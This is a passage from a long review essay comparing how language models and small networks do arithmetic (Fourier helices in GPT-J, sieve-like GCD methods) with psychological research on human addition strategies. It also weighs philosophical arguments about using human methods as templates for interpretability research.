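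Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, report less variety in methods than Zhong and colleagues did. They varied the learning rule, which is the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same circular method, and none produced Pizza. But one rule spread the calculation over about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, and another over about 254. The two results are compatible because Zhong and colleagues varied the architecture. The method seems to depend more on how a network is built than on how it learns, although this comparison rests on small networks trained on modular addition.

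### A helix in three language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* is the most direct attempt to show that they use circles too. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They began with how GPT-J represents single numbers. Its activity changed steadily as the numbers grew, but it also contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These repeating patterns are called Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a fourth period, 100, and proposed that the activity h(a) at the token for a number a has the form

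h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine quantities: the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles. C is a table of fitted coefficients that turns these nine quantities into the thousands of numbers in the model's activity. A steady climb combined with a circle makes a helix, like a screw thread, so they call the structure a generalized helix.

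Finding the last digit of 36 + 59 shows how the method works. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at the same point as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 is at the same point as 9, at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The number at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 95.

The circle of period 100 can supply the tens digit. Each unit is now 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Distinguishing 95 from 94 or 96 would take great precision, because they are less than four degrees away. But if the last digit has to be 5, the nearest candidates are 36 degrees away, so a rough reading is enough. The linear part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195. This idealized version uses neither the raw sum of 15 nor a carry.

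To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number's token with the helix for the right one. They then measured how far the score of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activity from the correct sum and two other nine-part approximations. One used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most and assumes nothing about numbers. The other used powers of a, such as a² and a³. They repeated the experiment on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer:

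| Task | Real activity | Helix | PCA | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the real activity, compared with 73% for PCA. That is impressive for a formula chosen in advance. A helix fitted to the same numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data.

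The helix did worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last is the most telling, because the model only has to repeat the number it was given. GPT-J's representation of a number must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be more structure, and limit their claim to addition.

They also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

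Placing numbers along a line and adding their positions might seem simpler than using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's own representations. A straight line fitted them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for totals below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Tiny errors in position can make a sum on a line wrong, while circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers well apart. This is good evidence for the critics' view that a network's methods are suited to the problems it faces, in this case noise.

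### Common divisors without Euclid

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. It makes a cleaner comparison than addition because addition has several standard human methods, while the greatest common divisor has one famous one, Euclid's. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and repeats until there is no remainder. The last number divided by is the answer. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, and 40 divides 120 exactly, so the answer is 40.

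Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, a model got 84.7% of random pairs right, but 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1. When Charton tested the divisors from 1 to 100 equally often, the model got only 13 of them right.

The model's mistakes were completely regular. If the true answer was 15, it answered 5. For 30 it answered 10, and for 7 it answered 1. It had learned a short list of divisors built from 2 and 5, the prime factors of 10, and it gave the largest one that divided both numbers. In base 10, a number's last digits are enough to show whether one of these divisors divides it.

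The greatest common divisors that Charton's models could produce depended on the base in which the numbers were written. In base 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, the model could produce 27 of the first 100 divisors, while in base 31, which is prime, it could produce only 1 and 31. Models trained in large bases later learned to use small primes such as 3, usually in order of size and after long periods without visible progress. Charton calls this method a sieve, because the model sorts the pairs of numbers into finer groups with each new prime, and writes that it "is not related to Euclid's algorithm".

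A researcher who had searched these models for Euclid's remainders would probably have wasted the effort. But the method is fairly familiar. Children learn to spot even numbers and multiples of 5 from the last digit, and they could find some common divisors the same way. Charton worked only from questions and answers, so the rules predict which answer a model gives but don't show how it checks the digits.

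Human teaching also suggested a better mix of training data. In the first experiments, nearly all the training numbers were large. Charton then gave the models as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, and compared this to the way children memorize easy cases before they attempt hard ones. In base 10, the number of correct divisors rose from 13 to 48, though the models still learned a sieve.

### A non-human guess is still a guess

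Kantamneni and Tegmark also brought prior expectations to their study of GPT-J. They took the Clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues, who had found it in a tiny network trained on a different kind of addition. They chose the period of 100 partly because it stood out in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared when they analysed 361, although later patching experiments supported it.

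Kantamneni and Tegmark's expectations matter most when they infer the Clock algorithm from the helix. They treat the helix for a + b, which appears at the final position, as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. But that helix represents the answer, and a network that averaged points, as in Pizza, or even one that added in columns, could also produce it. Telling these methods apart requires seeing how the MLPs build the helix, and they say they don't know the exact mechanism. They suspect trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them. So there is strong evidence that GPT-J represents numbers on circles, but much weaker evidence that it adds them by rotation.

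The evidence is also weakest for Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at arithmetic. Patching in the helix for the total had less effect there than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama uses a modified method, and they note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B respond to patterns unlike those in GPT-J. Beckmann and Queloz argue that running varied mechanisms in parallel is one of the main ways language models differ from people. If so, researchers who expect only circles could overlook as much of a model's method as those who expect only carries.

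The circles are also closer to school arithmetic than they look. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit of 6 + 9, which is what Quirke and Barez call base add. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits amount to a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. A researcher who began with the units column would have been looking for the right quantity, but not for the angle that encodes it.

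A sensible first guess about a network's method depends on how it receives numbers as well as on its architecture. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model with single-digit tokens, such as Gemma-2-9B, must do something extra to combine them, and Charton's models found different divisors when the numbers were written in different bases.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested one hypothesis drawn from human arithmetic, that GPT-J forgets to carry. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in another 27.9%. An answer that is 10 too low looks like a forgotten carry. If that were the cause, these errors should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but a list of the model's mistakes was enough to show that they weren't. A better explanation may be that numbers 10 apart, such as 85 and 95, sit at the same point on the circles of period 2, 5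 and 10, so GPT-J gives both of them high scores.

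## The view between: human strategies as a first guess, not a standard

The idea that GPT-J fails to carry came from human arithmetic. It was wrong, but it did little harm because it was easy to test. People who hold the middle view think researchers should use human strategies this way, as first guesses that evidence can overturn.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend a general version of this view in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They accept that anthropomorphic bias (crediting a system with human traits without sufficient evidence) is a real danger. But they think researchers have neglected anthropocentric bias (judging a system by human standards without a reason to apply them).

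### Failing a test, and passing it the wrong way

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance (how well a system does on a test) from competence (what it can do under ideal conditions). A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Researchers often warn that a model with a good score may lack competence, but they much less often consider that a model with a bad score may have it.

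Millière and Rathkopf call this second mistake auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence when something else may have caused it. In one of their examples, people handled nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models matched or outperformed the people.

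Their arithmetic example is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. The network had already formed its general circuit while its accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy was low because memorized answers interfered until later training removed them. Anyone who judged the network by its answers at that stage would have missed a working method.

Millière and Rathkopf also count limits on computation as auxiliary. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it on paper, and a model may fail in one pass but succeed with written working. Treating these limits as auxiliary is fair if the question is whether the model can add at all, but they are part of what needs explaining if the question is how it adds without written working.

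The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which treats a non-human method as incompetent because it is non-human. They argue that a model that learns a general algorithm for addition is competent at it, even if people use a somewhat different algorithm, because the model's method works on new sums. A table of memorized sums would not be competent, since it couldn't handle a sum that wasn't in it.

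This hypothetical example stipulates that the algorithm is general, but real networks are often messier. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a standard that doesn't refer to people. Roughly, a system understands something to the extent that it has an internal model that is more compact than a list of cases and supports reliable predictions. The table of sums fails this test, while the Clock algorithm does well. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems typically fall in between because their competence is spread over many fragments that each work only locally.

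### Marr's three levels

A system can add without using the human method. Marr (1982) explains how by distinguishing three levels, from top to bottom: what a system computes, how it computes it, and the hardware it runs on.

The top level also covers why the system computes what it does. Marr's cash register adds prices because of what we expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules define addition, however anyone writes the numbers or works out the total.

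The middle level includes both a representation, such as decimal digits, and an algorithm. Different hardware can run the same algorithm, so a child who adds from right to left may be using the same one as the register.

The choice of representation makes some facts easy to see and hides others. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in base 10 and powers of 2 are hard, while the reverse is true in binary. Charton's models, for example, found different common divisors in different bases.

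So a human strategy model can be right about the top level, the answers a network gives, and wrong about the middle level, the method it uses. Someone who assumes that a network adds 36 and 59 in columns will correctly predict that it answers 95, and that it gives the same answer for 59 + 36. They will also predict that it computes 6 + 9 = 15 and carries the 1. But if the network adds angles on circles instead, it can reach 95 without doing either.

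Even at the top level, we need to check which function the model computes. GPT-J gets about a fifth of sums wrong when both numbers are below 100, so it only approximates addition.

Marr thought that an algorithm is easier to understand by studying the problem it solves than by studying the mechanism that runs it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. This suggests that the best first guesses come from the task, as the carry in addition does.

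### One error in each direction

Long multiplication splits 47 × 36 into two partial products, 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, and adds them. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) tests whether Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B use partial products. After further training on multiplication, the models became much better at identifying the partial products of three methods: the standard one, the lattice method (which arranges the products of digits in a grid), and the Egyptian method (which relies on doubling). They reached only about 5% on a fourth method, repeated addition.

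The models improved on three methods at once, which suggests that they had not learned to multiply as people do. A model that used partial products would probably use one method at a time. The researchers then reversed the order and taught the models partial products first. If multiplication depended on partial products, this should have made it easier to learn, but performance fell for both models and all four methods.

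That doesn't prove that partial products play no part, since training on one task can damage performance on another for unrelated reasons. Patching would be a better test. But a model's ability to recognise the steps of a human method is weak evidence that it uses them. Millière and Rathkopf warn that interpretability research risks the same mistake, which they call anthropomorphic projection.

A researcher could make the opposite error with the fully trained modulo-113 network. A person adding 60 and 70 would first reach 130, so a researcher who didn't find that total inside the network might wrongly conclude that it had memorized its answers. Memorization can't explain why the network also correctly answers nearly all the sums it never saw in training.

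People can also make this error by comparing a network with an idealized person. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means tying the criteria for a capacity to an exaggerated sense of how well people typically perform. Adults mix methods, make mistakes and often just remember the answer, so judging a network that combines several rough methods against flawless column addition holds it to a standard that people often don't meet either.

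### What a search template is

An obvious objection is that researchers have nothing but people to compare language models with, since the models learn from human text and people are the only undisputed example of a thinker that uses language. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can, and presumably must, start with human capacities, but should treat them as search templates, not requirements.

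They take this idea from *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023), which uses the term "investigative kind" for a group of things that researchers presume belong together before they know why. Boyle's example is the polar bear. People saw big white bears in the Arctic and assumed they had something in common. Looking for big white bears was a good way to start, even though geneticists and ecologists ended up with different categories when they looked for what the bears shared. The brown bears of the ABC Islands, for example, have both polar bears and brown bears among their ancestors and can breed with either, so they count as polar bears in genetics but not in ecology.

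Boyle describes the starting definition as a hypothesis. When evidence conflicts with it, the evidence alone doesn't show whether the animal lacks the capacity or the definition was wrong. Her examples are capacities such as empathy and insight, but steps in a calculation raise the same problem. Quirke and colleagues found networks that use a three-valued carry. Someone could conclude that those networks don't carry, or that carrying comes in more forms than schools teach.

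### Does the first guess ever go away?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the first guess sets the terms for every later one. Quirke and colleagues revised the human carry procedure but still explained the model in terms of carrying. A researcher who starts by looking for column addition will choose sums, probes and patches suited to it, and probably won't end up with a method based on angles. Dacey (2016), in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, gives this worry some support from the study of animals. He argues that the habit of seeing animals as like ourselves can affect how scientists build models, design experiments, gather data and choose between explanations, and that a bias at one stage compounds at the next.

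Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their idea of a capacity as they learn more about a model's mechanisms. The revised idea changes what they look for next, and they may end up with categories that fit machines better than people. This correction could happen, but it isn't guaranteed.

Boyle's better reply is that starting from mechanisms doesn't avoid the problem. A researcher still has to decide how to divide a system into parts, and when a part of one system counts as the same as a part of another. Kantamneni and Tegmark also had a vocabulary, which was based on circles.

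Researchers can measure how much a set of concepts misses, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they compared their helix with PCA. The same comparison would work for carries and raw sums. Researchers can learn from it that they are missing an idea, but not what that idea is.

The other objection is that appealing to evidence doesn't settle when to give up on a template. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark about animal minds that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", but everyone in this dispute already favours evidence. Dacey agrees with the advice but points out that judgements about what counts as enough evidence can also be biased. Buckner adds that data can't settle a dispute about what a word means. Three decades of experiments on whether animals understand other minds only deepened the controversy, partly because the two sides meant different things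 by the question. A dispute over whether a network "carries" could easily persist for the same reason.

Boyle's account suggests a rough rule that a category belongs in a science only if no other category would support predictions and explanations there equally well. On this standard, researchers should keep the carry until some other quantity predicts a network's errors, and its responses to patching, at least as well. If one does, they can conclude that there was no such thing as the carry, that the word covered several different things, or that the carry is real but they had described it wrongly. Boyle admits that reasonable people may disagree about which conclusion to draw. Researchers also can't use the rule to test the carry against a rival that nobody has thought of.

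Dacey's remedy is a checklist of alternative explanations, including ones that nobody in the field favours. He bases it on experiments about racial bias. Telling people to think "safe" when they saw a black face reduced their bias, but telling them to think "accurate" didn't. Dacey infers that specific contrary information works better than a general demand for objectivity. Snap judgements about faces are very different from the study of neural networks, and he says his proposals need testing.

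*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close to such a checklist. It describes three strategies, each with its own demands and typical mistakes. For 47 × 36, a model could add 47 × 6 and 47 × 30, add 40 × 36 and 7 × 36, or round up to 50 × 36 and subtract 3 × 36. The right answer is 1,692. A model that rounded up but left out the subtraction would output 1,800, while one that split the 47 but left out 7 × 36 would output 1,440. Errors like these could be evidence for one strategy and against another. But all three strategies are human, so researchers would need to add some non-human ones to answer the critics.

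It may also be a mistake to expect each researcher to get the balance right alone. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* makes this argument about comparative psychology, where scientists disagree about which bias to guard against. It argues that no individual can justify choosing one principle over the other, but that the field benefits from having people on both sides. In interpretability, some teams could look for carries and others for circles, as long as they test their ideas on the same models.

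### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down to five questions:

1. **Is the human account settled?** If psychologists don't agree on how adults do 8 + 9, the case for borrowing their strategies is weaker. The middle view needs less agreement, since even a disputed strategy can suggest a useful experiment.
2. **What have researchers found inside language models?** Carries that affect the answers of models trained on text would help the first view. Methods with no human counterpart would help the critics.
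3. **What does behaviour show?** Marr held that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, which would make errors a good guide to method. But some sums may be hard for almost any method.
4. **Can tests reject a template?** The middle view depends on this more than the others do. If researchers nearly always find the structure they expected, a first guess is a standard in all but name.
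5. **Do other species and artificial systems arrive at the same methods?** If very different systems do, the task itself probably favours those methods, and human strategies are a reasonable place to start with a new one. The history of animal research, which includes a horse that seemed to do sums, is a reason to check such likenesses carefully.

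## Is the human account settled enough to borrow?

Psychologists have argued about how adults add 2 and 3 since at least 1972, when Groen and Parkman gave first-graders sums no harder than 5 + 4 and had them press a button for the answer. Response times rose by about 410 milliseconds per unit of the smaller number in these children, but by only 20 milliseconds in adults.

*Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) describes how Groen and Parkman reconciled the adult slope with their view that adults remember the answers. They suggested that memory fails on about 5% of trials and adults count instead. If the slope is 410 milliseconds per unit on those trials and zero on the rest, the average is 0.05 × 410 = 20.5 milliseconds per unit.

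This explanation works only if adults count as slowly as first-graders. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* puts adults' silent counting at about 125 milliseconds a step. At that speed, adults would have to count on 16% of trials to produce the same slope.

Ties, such as 3 + 3, were an exception. Children answered them quickly and took hardly any longer on larger ties, so Groen and Parkman concluded that children remember the answers. Adults take longer on small sums as the numbers get larger, and almost every later study has found the same. If adults remember all small sums, their times should be as flat as the children's times for ties.

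### Why remembering could take longer for larger sums

Most psychologists kept the idea that adults remember small sums and looked for reasons why memory might be slower for larger ones. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reviews several of these theories. Ashcraft and colleagues suggested that people search a mental addition table, starting from 0 + 0 and moving outwards. Ashcraft's group found that adults' times followed the square of the sum better than the sum itself, which would not be expected if adults were counting. But they tested only 12 people, and the sum and its square were so closely correlated (0.966) that it was hard to separate their effects.

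Another explanation is practice. Small sums appear more often in school textbooks, so children may form stronger memories of them.

Errors could matter too. Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes an account in which each answer a child gives, right or wrong, strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. In his example, 80% of the strength for 2 + 1 belongs to the answer 3, while the strength for 3 + 5 is spread over several answers. The child states a remembered answer only if its link is strong enough, and otherwise chooses a strategy again. Larger sums take more counting steps, so children make more mistakes on them and end up with weaker links to the right answer.

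Jamie Campbell's network interference model explains the slope by competition. When someone sees 3 + 4, similar sums such as 3 + 5 also become active in memory, and they all inhibit one another until one wins. The more similar the stored answers are, the longer this takes. For a smaller answer S and a larger answer L, the model computes their similarity as

similarity = log(L / (L − S))

With logarithms in base 10, this gives 0.70 for 4 and 5, but 1.18 for 14 and 15. Larger answers are harder to tell from their neighbours, so larger sums take longer.

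These theories make "retrieval" a less definite template than it sounds. Searching a network for an addition table is different from searching it for many stored sums that compete with each other.

### Counting too fast to notice

Barrouillet and Thevenot challenged all of these theories. They analysed the response times of 91 adults who had added every pair of numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Excluding ties, response times rose almost linearly, by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the sum. On average, 2 + 4 took 95 milliseconds longer than 2 + 1. They doubt that practice could explain such a gap, because people recognize a word only about 15 milliseconds faster than one that is 50 times rarer.

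They propose instead that adults still count, but so fast that they don't notice. In Uittenhove and colleagues' version, a person adding 3 and 2 represents the 3 as three items and steps through the number sequence to 3, then represents the 2 as two items and steps on to 4 and 5. Each step takes a few tens of milliseconds, and the person is aware only of the answer, so they think they remembered it. The process works only for numbers up to 4, because people can attend to only about four items at once.

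An experiment by Fayol and Thevenot also fits the idea of a fast procedure. They showed adults the operation sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, which sped up addition and subtraction but not multiplication. Seeing the sign early can't help anyone remember a particular answer, because the numbers haven't appeared yet, but it could prepare a general procedure.

In the finger-tracking experiment by Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues, people first moved their fingers towards the larger number, even when it came second in the sum. In sums that began with 5, each extra unit in the other number delayed the turn towards the answer by about 52 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that people move step by step along a mental number line. But the task may have encouraged people to add this way, since they had to point to their answers on a number line.

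The two counting accounts also differ on what people count. The finger movements suggest that people start from the larger number, whereas Uittenhove and colleagues propose that they step through both numbers. Children usually stop counting through both numbers and learn to start from the larger one, so it would be odd if the method they dropped were the one that became automatic.

### A dispute about which sums to include

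That last objection comes from Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, who defend retrieval. Much of their case concerns data that Uittenhove and colleagues collected from 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The key analysis used the 51 people who said they remembered nearly all the small sums. The slope in their times depends heavily on which sums go into it:

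| Sums included (no ties) | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4 | 47 ms |
| 1 plus a number from 5 to 9 | 7 ms |
| Totals of 7 to 10 with one number above 4, without 1s | −5 ms |
| The same, leaving out totals of 10 | 1 ms |
| Totals of 5 to 8, without 1s | 45 ms |

Uittenhove and colleagues rely on the contrast between the first row and the next two. Times rise when both numbers are 4 or less and are nearly flat otherwise, as their theory predicts.

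Chen and Campbell calculated the last row. They argue that totals of 10 are unusually easy because people often use them as intermediate steps in other sums, and that totals of 9 may be easier because they are close to 10. With those totals excluded, times rise in a nearly straight line from 5 to 8, and the trend doesn't change when one of the numbers passes 4.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply that the boundary disappears only if totals of 9 and 10 are left out. They found no sign in these data that people were faster on totals of 10 than on totals of 9. And if being close to 10 helps with totals of 9, it should also help with totals of 11, but people were much slower on those.

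Chen and Campbell's other evidence is harder to dismiss. If people step through both numbers, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long, but the 51 participants were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4. Campbell's model closely fits the times for the 12 smallest sums, with a correlation of 0.964. But Chen and Campbell acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the general speed advantage of sums with a 1 either.

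They also argue that practising a procedure should make people faster at other problems that use it. Practice at adding 0 to some numbers does speed up adding it to others, but practising 4 + 3 doesn't speed up 3 + 2. Campbell and Chen ran a stricter test in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, using three experiments with 108 people. If people add by counting, practising 4 + 3 should help with 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, because counting up three from 4 passes through both answers. It didn't, although the same kind of practice did help when people counted through the alphabet. This is probably the best evidence against fast counting, and the rejoinder doesn't answer it.

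The flat stretch in the times is a problem for Campbell's model, which predicts that larger totals should be slower there too. *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems* (Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues, 2021) found the same flat stretch for totals of 8 to 10 in every group tested, from first-graders to adults. But this doesn't clearly favour either side. When ties and sums with a 1 are left out, the smaller number averages 2.5 in totals of 8, and 3 in totals of 9 and 10. A child who counts up from the larger number would take about as many steps for a total of 10 as for 9, so a flat line against the total can't by itself show that people remember the answers.

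Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also thinks that their evidence for retrieval can be interpreted in other ways. The dispute between the two theories remains unresolved.

### Evidence from the brain

*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports an attempt to settle this dispute by scanning the brains of 128 people while they added small numbers in their heads. Some brain regions respond to larger sums in 8- and 9-year-olds, many of whom still count. Those regions should stop responding this way by adulthood if people switch from counting to memory, but not if they only get faster at counting.

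In the youngest group, activity rose with the sum in three regions, including the left intraparietal sulcus, a fold near the back of the brain involved in processing quantities. In the older groups, all three regions still responded when both numbers were 4 or less, but showed no reliable response when one of the numbers was 5 or more. Response times alone would not have shown this difference, because adults who answered aloud slowed by similar amounts, 59 milliseconds per unit for the smallest sums and 67 for the others. Those figures leave out totals of 10 but include sums with a 1.

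This favours fast counting, since retrieval theories don't predict a boundary at 4, but the evidence is modest. When the researchers compared the two kinds of sum directly in adults, the difference was significant in the intraparietal sulcus but not in the other two regions. Activity in a region that processes quantities might also reflect retrieval rather than counting, because retrieval in Campbell's model involves comparing the sizes of stored answers.

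People from different countries may also show the same pattern of response times for different reasons. In *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, Prado, Lu and colleagues (2013) scanned 27 Chinese and 26 American adults while they checked the answers to multiplications such as 3 × 4 and 6 × 7. Larger problems increased activity more in the Chinese group in regions that process the sounds of words, and more in the American group in the right intraparietal sulcus. Prado and colleagues suggest that the Chinese adults found larger products harder to remember, while the Americans more often worked them out. Because they studied multiplication, their result doesn't settle how people add 2 + 3, but it does show that it is risky to speak of "the human method" when schooling may change it.

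### What an average can hide

All these slopes are averages, and Siegler showed in 1987 that averages can mislead badly. He timed young children on simple sums and asked them after each one how they had done it. Their times, averaged over all trials, rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as Groen and Parkman had found. This pattern would usually be taken to mean that the children were counting up from the larger number.

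But the children reported counting up on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most children used at least three. Siegler called the problem of combining such trials "the perils of averaging". When he separated the trials by reported strategy, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times on trials where children said they had counted up, but never as much as 40% on the others.

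Suppose a child adding two numbers remembers the answer on 60% of trials, taking 1,000 milliseconds each time, and counts on the other 40%, taking 1,000 milliseconds plus 400 for each unit of the smaller number. The average times for smaller numbers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1,160, 1,320, 1,480 and 1,640 milliseconds, which form a straight line with a slope of 160. A researcher who saw only these averages would conclude that the child counts on every trial at 160 milliseconds a step, when the child actually counts on 40% of trials at 400 milliseconds a step.

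Circuits in language models carry the same risk, because researchers usually average over many prompts to find and test them. Nikankin and colleagues reported an average faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit. If a network used one method on 90% of sums and another on the remaining 10%, a circuit that reproduced the common method perfectly but had a faithfulness of only 0.5 on the other sums would still average 0.95. That score would look excellent even though the circuit missed half of what the network does on one sum in ten. A component that matters only for those sums would also have just a tenth of its effect in the average, so researchers might leave it out of the circuit.

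Siegler split the trials into groups and tested each group separately. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily than he could, because a network with fixed weights does essentially the same calculation each time it receives the same prompt, while a child may count to solve a sum one day and remember the answer the next. They can patch one sum at a time, group the sums by which components matter, and check whether a single circuit explains every group.

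### What people say they did

Siegler's method relied on children's reports, and his timing data suggest that those reports were fairly accurate. Adults' reports also fit their times to some extent. Uittenhove and colleagues found that, for sums above 10, adults' times rose with the smaller number when they said they had counted. When they said they had decomposed the sum, they were faster if the two numbers were further apart. That makes sense for sums such as 9 + 3, where the larger number is close to 10 and the smaller one is easy to split.

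The adults in this study reported retrieval for 97% of ties, 80% of other sums up to 10, and 24% of other sums above 10. They reported counting for about 15% of the sums in that last category, which leaves roughly 61% for decomposition, usually by first making 10.

These shares vary a lot between studies. An earlier study by LeFevre and colleagues also found retrieval on more than 80% of small sums, but on 47% of large ones, almost twice the share that Uittenhove and colleagues found. Metcalfe (2010) notes that Canadian university students use procedures, such as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 for 5 + 3, on up to 40% of basic additions.

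Some of the variation may come from how researchers ask. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that instructions change the strategies people say they use. Prado and colleagues take this to mean that instructions can make the reports inaccurate. Uittenhove and colleagues take it to mean that having to report can change how people add, so an accurate report may describe a method the person wouldn't normally use.

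Asking people about their strategies during the task may change what they do, so Uittenhove and colleagues timed them in one session and asked about strategies a week later. Chen and Campbell object that people had by then practised every sum six times. Some who had counted at first may have come to remember the answers. Their slow early trials would then be classified as retrieval, and those trials alone could produce a slope.

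People can also be wrong about how they have just done a sum. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds about 30 sessions of practice to see when they would discover counting up from the larger number. Some of the children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. If fast counting is real, adults make a similar mistake whenever they say they just remembered 2 + 3. Self-reports are useful evidence when response times support them, but they can't settle this dispute. There is even less reason to trust a language model's account of how it adds without checking it.

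### What researchers can borrow

The safest idea to borrow is that one system may use several methods. Both sides accept this about people, and Siegler found that individual children use more than one. Researchers should therefore not assume that a network uses a single algorithm for every sum. It is sensible to test ties, sums with a 1, totals of 10 and larger sums separately, although a network may divide sums in some other way.

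Research on language models can also safely borrow the effect of practice, within limits. Everyone in this dispute agrees that people get faster at sums they practise, but they disagree about whether practice replaces counting with memory or makes the counting faster. So if a model does better on sums that are common in its training text, that is a reason to look for an effect of frequency, but it doesn't show that the model has memorized those sums.

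If people make more errors or have more difficulty with larger numbers, that is weak evidence of how they calculate, because counting, competing memories and a mixture of strategies all produce this pattern.

Researchers can't assume that people look up small sums and calculate large ones. If fast counting is right, nearly the reverse is true for some sums, since adults would count to solve 2 + 3 but might remember 2 + 6. Until psychologists know whether people calculate or remember 2 + 3, a researcher can't call a network unlike a person for calculating it, or human-like for storing the answer. The evidence is better for sums such as 8 + 9. Most adults say they decompose them, their response times fit that description, and neither side in the dispute about small sums denies it.

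## Memory, counting and decomposition inside models

Retrieval, counting and decomposition should each leave different traces in a network. If a network retrieves the answer to 36 + 59, it should contain something specific to that pair of numbers that produces 95 directly. If it counts, its work should increase with the size of the smaller number. If it decomposes the sum, it should contain the answers to easier sums, and changing one of them should change the final answer in a predictable way.

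### Counting in a fixed number of layers

Psychologists inferred from response times that people were counting, but a language model takes as long to process 2 + 3 as 347 + 231, because every forward pass runs the same layers. Researchers therefore have to use a proxy for response time.

One proxy for how much work a model does on a sum is the probability it gives to the right answer. This is easy to measure, but it reflects the model's confidence rather than its work. A model could do the same calculation for two sums and still give one answer a lower probability because that number is rarer in its training text.

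Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, measured the layer at which the answer to an addition becomes readable in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. They took the step that normally turns the last layer's activity into a token and applied it after every layer, to see what the model would have produced if it had stopped there. In 500 additions with numbers and totals below 100, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. In 500 additions with numbers and totals up to 520, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only in the last layer.

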